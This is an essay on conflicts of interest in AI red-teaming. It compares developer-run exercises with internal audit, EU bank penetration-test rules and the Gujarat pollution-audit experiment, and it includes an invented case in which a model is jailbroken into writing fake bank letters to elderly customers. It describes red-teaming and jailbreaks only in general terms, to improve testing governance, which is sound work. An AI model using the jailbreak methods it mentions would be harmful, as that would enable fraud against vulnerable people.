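# Separation of duties and conflicts of interest in AI red-teaming

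## What a red team does and which duties can conflict

A red team is a group of people who attack a system with permission, to find its flaws before unauthorised attackers do. In AI the system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, or a product that runs on one. The testers know what the model must not do (help with a weapon, say, or reveal a customer's data) and try one phrasing after another to make it do so. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and three public events and summarises most such exercises in four steps: gather some critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out bad behaviour, and analyse the evidence so that the developer can reduce the problem and test later models for it.

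Most conflicts of interest arise in the fourth step, when someone has to decide how serious a finding is, who may read it, whether to fix the flaw and what to tell the public. In a programme that the developer runs, whoever makes these decisions works for the company whose product has the flaw.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, a table-top war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computing in the 1980s, when its independent evaluators began to imitate attackers on classified systems. Freelance hackers entered the field separately,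 and until about 2010, as Singh and colleagues recount, most companies were more likely to threaten them than to thank them. Google, Facebook and others then set up bug bounties, which are standing offers of payment for reports of flaws. Microsoft founded an AI red team in 2018, and in August 2023 thousands of visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON attacked eight language models in a single public event.

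In computer security, a red team examines a whole organisation, including its staff and procedures, unlike a penetration test, which looks for ways into a defined target. An AI red team mostly works by typing prompts into a model. One security practitioner told Singh and colleagues that his profession reacts to exercises about fairness or ethics by saying "that's not really red-teaming". People who do the work for a living also disagree about what it is. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff of outsourcing firms described it as simulating adversaries, while a risk manager compared it to content moderation. So a developer who promises only to "red-team" a model has not specified what will be done, by whom or for how long.

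A jailbreak is an input or technique that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. Jailbreaks are often written in ordinary sentences, so people with no hacking skills can find them. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw. For example, "This model will forge invoices if someone asks in the right way" describes a flaw, while the exact text that gets the invoice is an exploit.

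Testing also differs by who does it. In first-party testing the developer uses its own staff, in second-party testing it hires a contractor, and in third-party testing outsiders do the work without being hired or controlled by the developer. (Embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a developer with nearly an employee's access, don't fit neatly into any of these categories.) *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on the reporting of AI flaws, treats the three as a spectrum of independence and credits third parties with a wider range of people and expertise, speed, and no conflicts of interest. The last claim goes too far, because an outsider whom the developer does not pay may still hope for a job there, own shares in a competitor or want publicity.

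### What a clean result is worth

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring rule, so different models' scores can be compared. Red-teamers change their questions according to the answers, and the failures they find are hard to turn into a score. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing and wrote that it would like to be able to say that one system had been red-teamed better than another. In an audit, the auditor checks an organisation or product against an existing standard and gives an opinion on whether it conforms. The security researchers Wood and Duggan insisted in 2000 that red-teaming "is not an audit". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) repeats the reason, which is that people who mistake it for an audit may share less about possible weaknesses.

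A red team can prove that a weakness exists by producing it, but it cannot prove that there are none. CSET therefore advises reading the results as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the texts a chat model accepts, and the developer may change the model after the test. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says that existing practice aims for coverage, a view of everything a system might do wrong, but concedes that the field has no coherent theory behind it. Without a theory, nobody can say what share of the possible failures an exercise covered.

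How much we learn from a failed search for flaws depends on how hard people looked. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared, crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two companies continued expert testing for six or seven months before release. "We found no serious flaw" could be an honest summary of either. A developer who wants a clean result can therefore shorten the exercise, pick testers who lack the relevant expertise, or leave out the worrying topic, all without writing anything false in its report.

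### What accountants keep apart

In accounting, a clerk who can approve an invoice, pay it and record the payment can pay himself without anyone else noticing. Separation of duties means dividing a process so that no one person or body controls every step and can hide an error or abuse. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, sets this rule for them in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). Under these standards, managers should have different people authorise a transaction, process and record it, review it, and handle any assets involved. For computer systems, this may mean that different people design, test and install them.

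GAO acknowledges that two employees can defeat separation of duties by colluding. It also says that managers with too few staff to divide the work should design another control. The standard therefore does not require separation in every case, which matters for AI because only the developer can retrain its own closed model.

A conflict of interest is a stake, tie or loyalty that gives someone a reason to favour one result over the accurate one. Even an honest person can have one. Separation of duties does not necessarily remove the conflict. For example, two colleagues who each hold a large block of the company's shares can check each other's work and still share the same reason to want favourable results. Equally, a tester who has no stake but controls every step can leave an honest mistake hidden.

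The analogy with bookkeeping is weaker in one respect, because a reviewer can check accounts against the bank balance but has no similar record for checking the severity of a jailbreak. Of the 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues classified, 69 dealt only with risks on which people disagree about what counts as harm, such as hate speech. When the right grade is open to argument, a stake in the result can bias the grade more easily, and the bias is harder to detect.

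### Seven duties and one finding

A red-team engagement involves at least seven duties. The table's third column describes a typical programme that a developer runs itself, with some hired help.

| Duty | What its holder decides | Usual holder | How a stake can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission and pay | Whether to test, who does it, with how much time and money | Developer | Testers who want the next contract soften bad news |
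| Set the scope | Which version, which harms, what kind of access | Developer | The worrying topic stays outside |
| Test | What to try and when to stop | Staff, contractors or a crowd | Testers go where success comes quickly |
| Grade the finding | How serious it is, or whether it counts at all | Developer | A lower grade saves a launch date |
| Store it | Who may read the transcript and the exploit | Developer, often with a copy at the contractor | Convenience wins over secrecy, or evidence disappears |
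| Fix it | Whether to repair, how, and whether the repair works | Developer | A patch for one wording passes for a cure |
| Publish it | What outsiders learn, and when | Developer | A serious flaw shrinks to half a sentence |

In an invented case, a developer plans to release a chat model in four weeks. Its head of safety, who reports to the head of product, commissions a two-week exercise and pays a small security firm to join three employees in the testing. She limits the exercise to English text because the image feature is running late. The company handles commissioning and scope by itself, and testing is the only duty it shares. On the sixth day Marta, who works for the security firm, gets the model to write convincing fake letters from a bank to its elderly customers. Her method works in seven attempts out of ten.

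Marta calls the finding severe. The head of safety grades it moderate, arguing that a competent fraudster could write such letters anyway. The argument is reasonable, but it also lets the company keep its release date. The transcripts, including the exploit, go into the company's ordinary bug tracker, which several hundred employees can open. An engineer adds a filter that catches Marta's wording, reruns her ten attempts, sees ten refusals and closes the ticket. Nobody tries a paraphrase, and Marta is already with another client. The release document says that outside experts tested the model and that the company addressed the issues they raised. Under its contract, Marta's firm cannot comment.

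The company held six of the seven duties alone and took part in the seventh. Nobody lied, and each decision can be defended on its own, but combining the duties caused damage. The woman who graded the finding was also responsible for the launch, so she had something to lose by grading it high. The engineer who wrote the repair also judged whether it worked. The company both set the scope and wrote the public summary, so a reader has no way to learn that nobody tested images.

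Conventional computer security partly addresses this through rules of engagement, which the red team and its host agree on before work begins, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025). The rules cover scope and legal protection, and can also set expectations for repair, disclosure and the date of publication. AI red teams often have no explicit mechanism of this kind. Rules agreed in advance could have given Marta a retest and the right to see the summary, though they would not have changed who graded her finding.

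### Six real exercises

The best early evidence of how closely the invented company resembles real ones is the comparison by Feffer and colleagues, which covers public accounts of six exercises up to 2023 (on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models at DEF CON). They found no agreed definition, scope or standard for reporting. Some organisers looked for a specific danger to national security and others for anything "harmful". Only three of the six accounts included examples of the bad behaviour, and none gave the full cost. All six exercises found problems, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. That alone proves little, since the developers may have fixed the problems that mattered, but the accounts of the fixes were often too thin for an outsider to tell. Feffer and colleagues suspect that an internal team may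 never recommend blocking a release because its interests conflict, while an external team might recommend it but usually lacks the power to block one. They offer this as an explanation and do not document a case of a suppressed recommendation. Their sample is also small and now dated. Still, the pattern they describe is what we would expect from the seven duties.

Majumdar and colleagues argued in 2025 that red-teaming began as a way of questioning plans but, in AI, has narrowed to hunting for flaws in a finished model. They propose a second, broader kind that follows a system through seven stages, from the first idea to its retirement, and starts by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. A developer who brings in testers only after building the model has already decided that question. They also want organisations to track each finding, fix the riskiest problems first and check that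 the fixes cause no new ones. Without this process, they write, red-teaming is merely "performative". The proposal is untested, and they acknowledge that practices from computer security may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically.

### Leaked exploits and trophy hunting

A red team can go wrong in two further ways, even if whoever pays it behaves perfectly. The first is to spread working exploits. Anyone who obtains an exploit can use it, and flaws in language models can last a long time. Feffer and colleagues found that flaws had mostly persisted even after researchers warned the developers. A method that succeeds against one company's model may also succeed against a rival's. Every copy of Marta's transcript, in the tracker or on a contractor's laptop, is therefore a risk to people who had no part in commissioning the test. The second is to keep everything secret, which prevents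 others from learning from the attacks. Anthropic once released a set of 38,961 red-team attacks to help others test their models, which a rule of total secrecy would have prevented.

The second is to compete for reputation. Prizes, conference talks and job offers tend to reward findings that are quick to produce, easy to count or startling, and those are not necessarily the dangerous ones. Even without a prize, some testers under time pressure in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to provoke, so harder risks may have gone entirely untested. A scoreboard strengthens this tendency because a tester who earns credit for each jailbreak gains more by filing ten variants of an easy one than by working for a month on a hard one that may never work.

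## Dividing roles inside the organisation being tested

In the invented case of the forged bank letters, the finding was weakened after Marta had done her part. The head of safety, who graded it, reported to the head of product, whose release date the finding threatened. A head of product can overrule a red team without giving an order, by shortening the next exercise, asking for second opinions until the launch is over, or holding the delay against whoever caused it when promotions come up.

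A head of communications would have different reasons to interfere. He may welcome an alarming result, because warning the public about its own product can make a company seem honest and the product seem powerful. But he will like some results better than others, and a red team under him has little to gain from reporting that a filter hasn't worked for months. *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Jen Weedon, who researches red-teaming at Columbia University, as saying that a red team's place in the organisation chart shapes its incentives.

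### The three lines

Most listed companies, and banks especially, divide responsibility for risk according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model, which Schuett (2023) describes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The first line is the people who make and sell the product, and they have the main responsibility for managing its risks. The second line is specialists in risk, security or compliance, who help the first line but also monitor and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in running the business. It examines whether the company's risk management works, and it reports to the board of directors, not to senior management.

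The third line, internal audit, exists because outside directors work part-time and know mostly what the executives tell them. The chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far it can trust the chief risk officer, for instance by reporting that the method behind the estimate is flawed.

A red team can belong to different lines, depending on whom it reports to. Marta's three colleagues worked under the head of product, which put them in the first line regardless of their job titles. Had they worked for a risk officer with no launch to defend, they would have been in the second. Internal auditors would usually check whether the first two lines had done what they told the board they had done. They wouldn't normally attack the model themselves, though Schuett suggests they could hire an outside red team to look for weaknesses in a developer's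 security.

### Who would audit an AI developer?

Schuett wants developers of the most capable models to set up internal audit teams that look for ineffective risk management and report it to the board. In one of his examples, the people who build a model often evaluate it too. Because they want to release it, they may play down a worrying result, perhaps without noticing. An auditor could sit in on the discussion and challenge overly favourable interpretations. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also published safety frameworks that commit them to pausing if their safeguards fall short. A pause would be extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. Schuett would have auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents.

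He adds a use that internal audit doesn't typically have. Suppose an engineer thinks a model is dangerous and her research lead threatens to fire her if she speaks up. She could go to an auditor who doesn't answer to management, and since the auditor is still a colleague, she could show him confidential material.

Studies from other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These are correlations, and well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors.

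Internal audits can delay a release and are hard to staff. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the risk assessments, and that repeating the work could have added weeks or months. Few people know both AI and auditing, and nobody has yet developed audit methods for these models. He suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI-governance specialists in auditing. Senior managers also often find informal ways to influence their auditors, so he considers outside reviewers a necessary complement.

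Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, show that the cost of an internal audit depends heavily on what the auditors examine. Auditing the model itself requires scarce specialists, and the results become outdated as people find new jailbreaks. Auditing the company's governance (who decides, who can override whom, and whether bad news reaches the decision-makers) requires mainly interviews and documents. It costs the least and its results stay valid the longest, but it can miss the real problem. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures on paper while known vulnerabilities stayed open.

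Even an inexpensive audit would do a good deal to address conflicts of interest in red-teaming. An auditor needs no training in machine learning to compare Marta's report with the summary that the board received and ask who changed "severe" to "moderate". He would need help to judge whether "moderate" was the right grade.

The company also has to choose between internal and external auditors. Employees can read secret material without sending it outside the company, but the public may feel that the company is checking its own work. Auditors who transfer from the safety team could end up checking controls they designed, unless the company makes them wait first. An outside firm looks more independent, but it has to receive the most sensitive information and may also sell consultancy to the same client. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which an in-house head of audit brings in outside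 specialists for particular jobs. They argue from professional standards and from practice elsewhere, so how well the mixture would work at an AI developer is still a guess.

Few developers have publicly committed to dividing roles in this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. Seven companies got zero for internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75% and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25%. The scores measure published commitments, so a company with an audit team that it never mentions would still get zero. A company that copied its peers' best commitment on each governance criterion would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%, so a lack of precedent can't be the whole explanation for the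 low scores.

### Where four companies put their red teams

Microsoft's AI Red Team works alongside the product developers. Tori Westerhoff, who leads its operations, says in the Microsoft Research podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* that her team tests products before anyone outside can use them. She compares the team to an indicator light on a car. Other people do the full measurements, and the product and platform-security teams do the repairs. So Microsoft separates testing from fixing, unlike the invented company. The host adds that the team's work directly informs top executives. Neither the host nor Westerhoff says whether the red team can hold back a product.

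According to Goldman, the red teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind sit closer to technical security and research. OpenAI's red-teaming feeds into its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks. Schuett writes that under the 2023 version, the board takes part in certain decisions and can overrule senior management. OpenAI also announced a Safety Advisory Group with members from several departments. Google DeepMind had a Responsibility and Safety Council, which Schuett says dealt mostly with the company's ethics principles. Both companies may have changed these arrangements since.

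Anthropic provides the clearest example of a red team's results delaying a launch. According to Hvylya's *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room*, which retells a TIME investigation, a controlled trial in February 2025 indicated that an unreleased version of Claude could help terrorists make biological weapons. Five members of the company's Frontier Red Team left a conference and studied the results for hours in a hotel room, but still weren't sure the model was safe. Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days. It is unclear from the account who made that decision or whether the team could have insisted on a longer delay.

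That uncertainty is common. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like a pause, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic makes a related complaint about the company's rules on when a model needs stricter safeguards. The critic writes that Anthropic promises to make a good argument that a model is safe, and also decides what a good argument is. Anthropic would still decide this if it moved the red team to another department.

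### Anthropic's red team and its reputation

In September 2025 Goldman reported that the Frontier Red Team, then about 15 researchers, belonged to Anthropic's policy division under the co-founder Jack Clark, and that the company had explicitly told it to publicise its findings. Most of Anthropic's other safety and security teams worked under the technical leadership. Goldman described the red team's purposes as finding risks, telling the public about them, and marketing the company as safe. Weedon thought the arrangement probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington and showed "how security and safety talk doubles as strategy".

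Clark confirmed the placement and called it a "very intentional decision". In his view, the team's evidence should guide both the company's choices and the public debate. He expected the work to lead eventually to a much larger market for AI, but said its main purpose was safety, not products. Logan Graham, who leads the team, told Goldman that the public needs to know about these risks. He has also gone on television to call for industry-wide standards, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*.

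In 2026 Anthropic moved the Frontier Red Team out of its policy arm and into a new body, the Anthropic Institute, together with its researchers on the economy and on AI's effects on society. Sarah Heck runs Public Policy as a separate team, but the red team is still under Clark, who leads the institute as Head of Public Benefit. The institute's declared goal is to tell the world what the company is learning. The red team does not do all of the company's adversarial testing. Anthropic lists "policy vulnerability testing" separately from the research on the team's blog.

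One advantage of the arrangement is that neither Clark nor Heck has a product to launch. The danger is in what the team chooses to work on and announce. A report that Claude does well in hacking contests both warns the public and advertises Claude, whereas a report that Anthropic ignored a warning would only embarrass the company. Nobody has produced evidence that the team softened or invented a finding for publicity, and Anthropic did accept a ten-day delay because of one doubtful result. But the suspicion is hard to dispel while the company decides what its red team may publish. In *Anthropic Against Itself*, Leicht argues more broadly that Anthropic can no longer combine the roles of neutral authority, policy advocate and political renegade. Splitting the institute from the policy team separates two of those roles on the organisation chart, but the same company still employs both teams.

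### How European banks divide a red-team test

Large European banks must follow much stricter rules when they test their computer security. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 EU law on the financial sector's computer systems, requires selected banks, insurers and exchanges to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years (Article 26, available on EUR-Lex). In such a test, a red team imitates the criminals or spies who would plausibly attack that particular institution, and it attacks the live systems that customers use. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the details and follows TIBER-EU, an earlier framework that European central banks developed for these tests.

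Suppose the responsible public authority writes to a large bank on 1 January to announce a test. The bank can't decline. It appoints a senior employee to lead the test and, by 1 April, sends the authority a plan and a code name. The leader then forms a control team, a handful of staff who manage the test and keep it secret from their colleagues. The authority checks who is on it. By 1 July the bank proposes which of its critical functions the test will cover. Its management board must approve the scope, and then the authority must approve it too. In Marta's case the head of safety could leave out images by herself, whereas at the bank both the board and the authority would have to approve a scope with an omission like that.

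Next, an outside firm called the threat-intelligence provider spends about four weeks finding out who might attack this bank and how. It proposes scenarios, and the leader of the control team picks at least three, at most one of which may be speculative. The authority must approve the firm's report. The people who decide what a realistic attack looks like are therefore not the people who will carry it out. One company may supply both groups, but the intelligence staff must then work separately from the testers and may not report to them.

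The testers attack for at least twelve weeks. Every week they report to the control team and to the test manager, an official of the public authority who follows this one test from beginning to end. If the testers get stuck, the control team can help them continue so that they can still try the remaining stages of the attack. Nobody can change the targets or the timetable during the test unless both the leader of the control team and the test managers agree.

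Meanwhile the bank's own defenders, the blue team, don't know about the test, because expecting one would make them more alert than usual and spoil the result. If they notice the intruders and raise the alarm, the control team quietly keeps the response from escalating. The defenders learn about the test when the attack is over. The testers then have four weeks to write their report. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the defenders, whose incentives are opposite to the testers', write their own report, and the two sides replay the whole attack together.

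Once the authority has confirmed that both reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary of the findings and a repair plan. The plan must give the cause of each weakness, the people responsible for fixing it, the expected completion date and the risk of not fixing it. The test that began on 1 January ends in late February of the following year if everyone uses all the time allowed, the attack lasts the minimum twelve weeks and the approvals are immediate.

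### Vetting, data and internal testers

Before the bank signs a contract with outside testers, it must show the authority that they qualify, and the authority can block the contract. The European Commission asks for five references from earlier tests, a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two more testers with two years each. The testers also need insurance against their own misconduct or negligence. The threat-intelligence staff may not defend the same bank at the same time or provide it other services that could create a conflict of interest. In exceptional circumstances, a bank that can't find people who meet all the conditions may hire others if it takes steps against the extra risk and records them.

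After the test, the testers must securely delete the passwords and keys they captured, remove their malicious software and safely dispose of any other data they collected. They may not disclose the results without authorisation. While the test is running, only people who need to know about it may have information on it. The bank must also keep sensitive details out of later reports if the test managers ask it to. Marta's transcripts were in a bug tracker open to several hundred employees, which would have broken most of these rules.

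DORA allows some institutions to use their own employees as testers, but not banks that the EU classes as significant. The authority must approve the arrangement and be satisfied that the institution avoids conflicts of interest when designing and running the test. The threat-intelligence provider must still come from outside, and at least every third test must use external testers. The Commission counts a mixed team as internal, so an institution can't use one to meet the external-tester requirement. It also requires internal testers to have worked for the institution or its group for at least twelve months, and the institution must disclose their use in its reports.

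Even so, the bank keeps a good deal of control. It chooses and pays the testers, writes the summary and proposes the order of repairs. Article 13, on the repair plan, doesn't require the testers to check whether the repairs work. The authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules, but this doesn't certify that the bank is secure. The public can't read the findings. But unlike at the invented AI company, an official with no stake in the bank's sales sees the scope, the testers' report and the defenders' report before the bank writes its summary.

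Even the official who manages the test may have mixed motives. If the test manager also supervised the bank day to day, its staff might hide weaknesses from him instead of learning from the test. The European Commission therefore strongly encourages authorities to keep test managers from supervising the same bank during the test, but does not require it. The Commission cites experience with TIBER-EU for many of its choices, but gives no figures on whether this separation uncovers more flaws.

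### Applying the bank rules to AI

Each of the bank's roles has a rough counterpart at an AI developer.

| Role in the bank test | Counterpart in an AI exercise | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Control team | A few employees outside product and communications, with access to the board | A small developer may have no such people |
| Threat-intelligence provider | Outside experts on fraud, weapons or other misuse, who choose the scenarios | A new model may enable crimes with no track record to study |
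| Testers | A firm like Marta's | In a young field, few people have five earlier assignments to show |
| Defenders who are not told | Staff who watch for abuse and close accounts | Before release there are no ordinary users to watch |
| Test manager | An official who can reject the scope or the testers | Some public authority needs the power and the expertise |

Whatever the law already requires, an AI developer could adopt much of this voluntarily. It could let outside experts choose the scenarios, give the control team a direct route to the board and have both sides write reports. But a company can't appoint the public authority in the last row, and without an official from that authority, the control team is made up only of employees whose employer wants to launch.

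Time is another obstacle. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. Twelve weeks of attack would take up 84 of those days, not counting the time needed to agree a scope and write a report. A developer could test its permanent systems, such as abuse monitoring, on the banks' timetable and use shorter exercises for each new model, but the shorter exercises would be under the most pressure from the release date.

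The bank rules also depend on the institution being able to repair what the testers find, but many well-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* gives the example of pictures altered slightly so that image-recognition programs misidentify them, a problem researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress. A repair plan with an expected completion date makes little sense for such a flaw. The paper proposes recording the general weakness separately from each way of exploiting it, and surrounding the model with other defences that make attacks harder. In Marta's case, the engineer could close the ticket for her exact wording but leave the ticket for persuasive fraud open.

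A bank also has a selfish reason to want an honest test, because it loses money and customers if thieves get into its payment system. The developer in Marta's case loses nothing directly when a fraudster writes to an elderly stranger. Graham drew the same contrast for Goldman between an ordinary security red team, which protects the organisation from outsiders, and his own, which protects society from the company's models. A developer therefore has a weaker motive than a bank to look hard for weaknesses, and would need more outside checking to reach the same result.

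Finally, a flaw in one developer's model may exist in its rivals' models too. In a similar case, DORA lets banks that depend on the same computing supplier run one joint test, directed by a single bank, when separate tests could harm the supplier's other customers. The supplier can then make the repair for all of them. But if Marta's wording works on three companies' models, each company has to make its own repair, and somebody must first tell the other two. Testers bound by the banks' confidentiality rules could not tell them without permission from their client, which competes with the companies at risk.

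## Who chooses and pays the outside testers

Marta graded the forged bank letters "severe", and the developer later changed the grade. The security firm that employed her could have changed it first. The firm hoped for another contract, and the developer could hire a different firm next time, so a director who read Marta's draft had a reason to suggest "moderate" before the developer saw it. The developer would then have received a mild report from an outside expert without asking for one.

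### When a mild report pays

Suppose the firm cares only about money. It will shade the report, which means writing it milder than the evidence supports, when

*d* × *V* > *p* × *F*.

*V* is the profit the firm expects from future work for this client, and *d* is how much a mild report raises its chance of getting that work. *F* is what the firm loses if somebody detects the shading, and *p* is the chance that they do.

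In an invented example, the future work is worth $400,000. The firm thinks it has a 90% chance of getting that work after a mild report and a 40% chance after a harsh one, so *d* is 0.5 and a mild report is worth an extra $200,000 on average. Detection would cost the firm $1 million in business from other clients, but the firm thinks the chance of detection is only 5%, so the expected loss is $50,000. Shading the report is therefore profitable, and would remain so until the chance of detection reached 20%.

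| Remedy | Term it changes | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| An outside body picks the tester and pays a fixed fee | *d* | If mildness no longer wins work, it is worth nothing |
| A ban on selling the client other services | *V* | If half of the $400,000 was consulting, mildness is worth $100,000, which still beats $50,000 |
| A compulsory change of tester every few years | *V* | Work for this client runs out, but other clients may also like a mild tester |
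| Repeat checks by someone else | *p* | At a 30% chance of detection, the expected loss is $300,000 |
| Fines or loss of a licence | *F* | At $5 million the expected loss is $250,000, if the firm has that much to lose |
| Publishing who paid | *p*, a little | Readers may look harder, but the reward stays the same |

The formula doesn't account for conscience, or for a cheaper way to please a client, which is to do very little testing and charge a low price.

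### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best test of these remedies comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, each plant likely to pollute heavily had needed a yearly report from a certified auditor, who visited three times and measured pollution from its pipes and chimneys. The plant chose the auditor and paid for the report. The average price was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), but the work should have cost about 40,000 for a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the sample. Presumably many auditors did not take all the readings they reported.

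Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers beforehand that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules were strict on paper. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report, audit teams had to be recertified every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The three-year limit was weak because an auditor known for leniency could lose one plant and find another that wanted a lenient auditor.

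The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new terms:

- A random draw, and no longer the plant, decided which auditor came.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. That covered the work and left a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and typically about ten days after the audit.
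- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the same colleges also took readings at a sample of plants audited under the old terms, where the auditors did not know that anyone might check their readings. For particles in chimney smoke, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. A reading slightly below the limit attracts less attention than a very low one. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

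The new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks. Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms in the same year and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new ones, so a different choice of auditors does not explain the improvement. About six months after the last visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new terms (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the drop.

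The large effect of changing auditors' incentives in Gujarat suggests that their bias was not purely psychological. Bazerman and others, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, suggested that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it impossible to stay impartial, however hard they try. If that fully explained the bias, changing the incentives would have done little.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so nobody can say which had the most effect. They give reasons to think that each change needs the others. Without repeat checks, a plant could bribe the auditor on top of the fixed fee. Auditors known for leniency would still win customers if they weren't assigned at random, and auditors who wanted to take the readings couldn't afford to if the fee were too low.

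### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other sectors, but the basic arrangement is the same in AI, where a developer usually chooses its outside tester, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. The lesson about price also seems to apply. If the fee covers a week of work, the tester cannot spend a month on the model, no matter who chose the tester.

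Repeat checks are harder to apply to red-teaming than to pollution audits, where a second visit to a chimney measures the same thing as the first. A second tester can rerun a reported jailbreak to confirm it, but if the first tester reported nothing and a second team finds something, the second team may only be luckier or more skilful. Repeating the work would therefore expose exaggerated findings far more reliably than missing ones, even though the client would like findings to be missing.

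Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. The AI equivalent would be to plant a known weakness in the version under test. That would expose testers who hide findings or barely look, though only for weaknesses similar to the planted one. A reviewer could also compare the tester's logs with its report to catch omitted findings, but this would not reveal weaknesses the tester deliberately avoided finding.

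Gujarat also had a regulator that punished polluters. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the utilities of about one in ten sampled plants. It kept its harshest penalties for the plants furthest above the pollution limit, and those were the plants that cleaned up. A truthful report about an AI model may not lead to any fixes if nobody can penalize the developer for ignoring it.

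Finally, the experiment had plenty of auditors to assign. In the first year 42 firms took part, and more auditors wanted to work under the new terms than the researchers could use. Far fewer organisations can test a leading AI model, and they specialise. If a fraud expert were randomly assigned to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, the report would be independent but of little value.

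### Credit ratings and company accounts

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares today's market for AI testing with the market for credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. Banks paid credit rating agencies to grade the safety of the mortgage bundles they sold, and a bank that didn't get the top grade, AAA, from one agency could go to another. The agencies gave top grades to bundles of risky loans, and investors relied on those grades until the housing market collapsed. Reformers in finance have mostly left the choice of tester with the client.

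Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that connect this kind of error with money. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's monitoring team judged complex debt more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and that the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency had more business at stake, as the formula predicts if *V* matters. Neither study was an experiment. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the agencies to agree to payment in advance. That makes it harder for a client to withhold the fee over a bad rating, but the client can still go elsewhere next time.

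The accounting scandal at the energy company Enron led to a different remedy. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts how Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from the company in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limited the other services an auditor may sell to a company it audits. It also set up a nonprofit overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit listed companies and investigates and fines auditors.

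The act therefore lowered *V* and raised *p* and *F*, but it did not change *d*, because companies still chose and paid their auditors. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator had asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress declined. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform in any industry that fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

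### Contract terms and disclosure

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, has a standard called AEF-1 for its members. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, helped to write the standard and has published an account of how it applies AEF-1. SecureBio accepts no funding that depends on the results of a test and lets no developer control its work through money or a role in the organisation. It asks some companies to cover the cost of testing and takes nothing from others, and it states which in its public reports.

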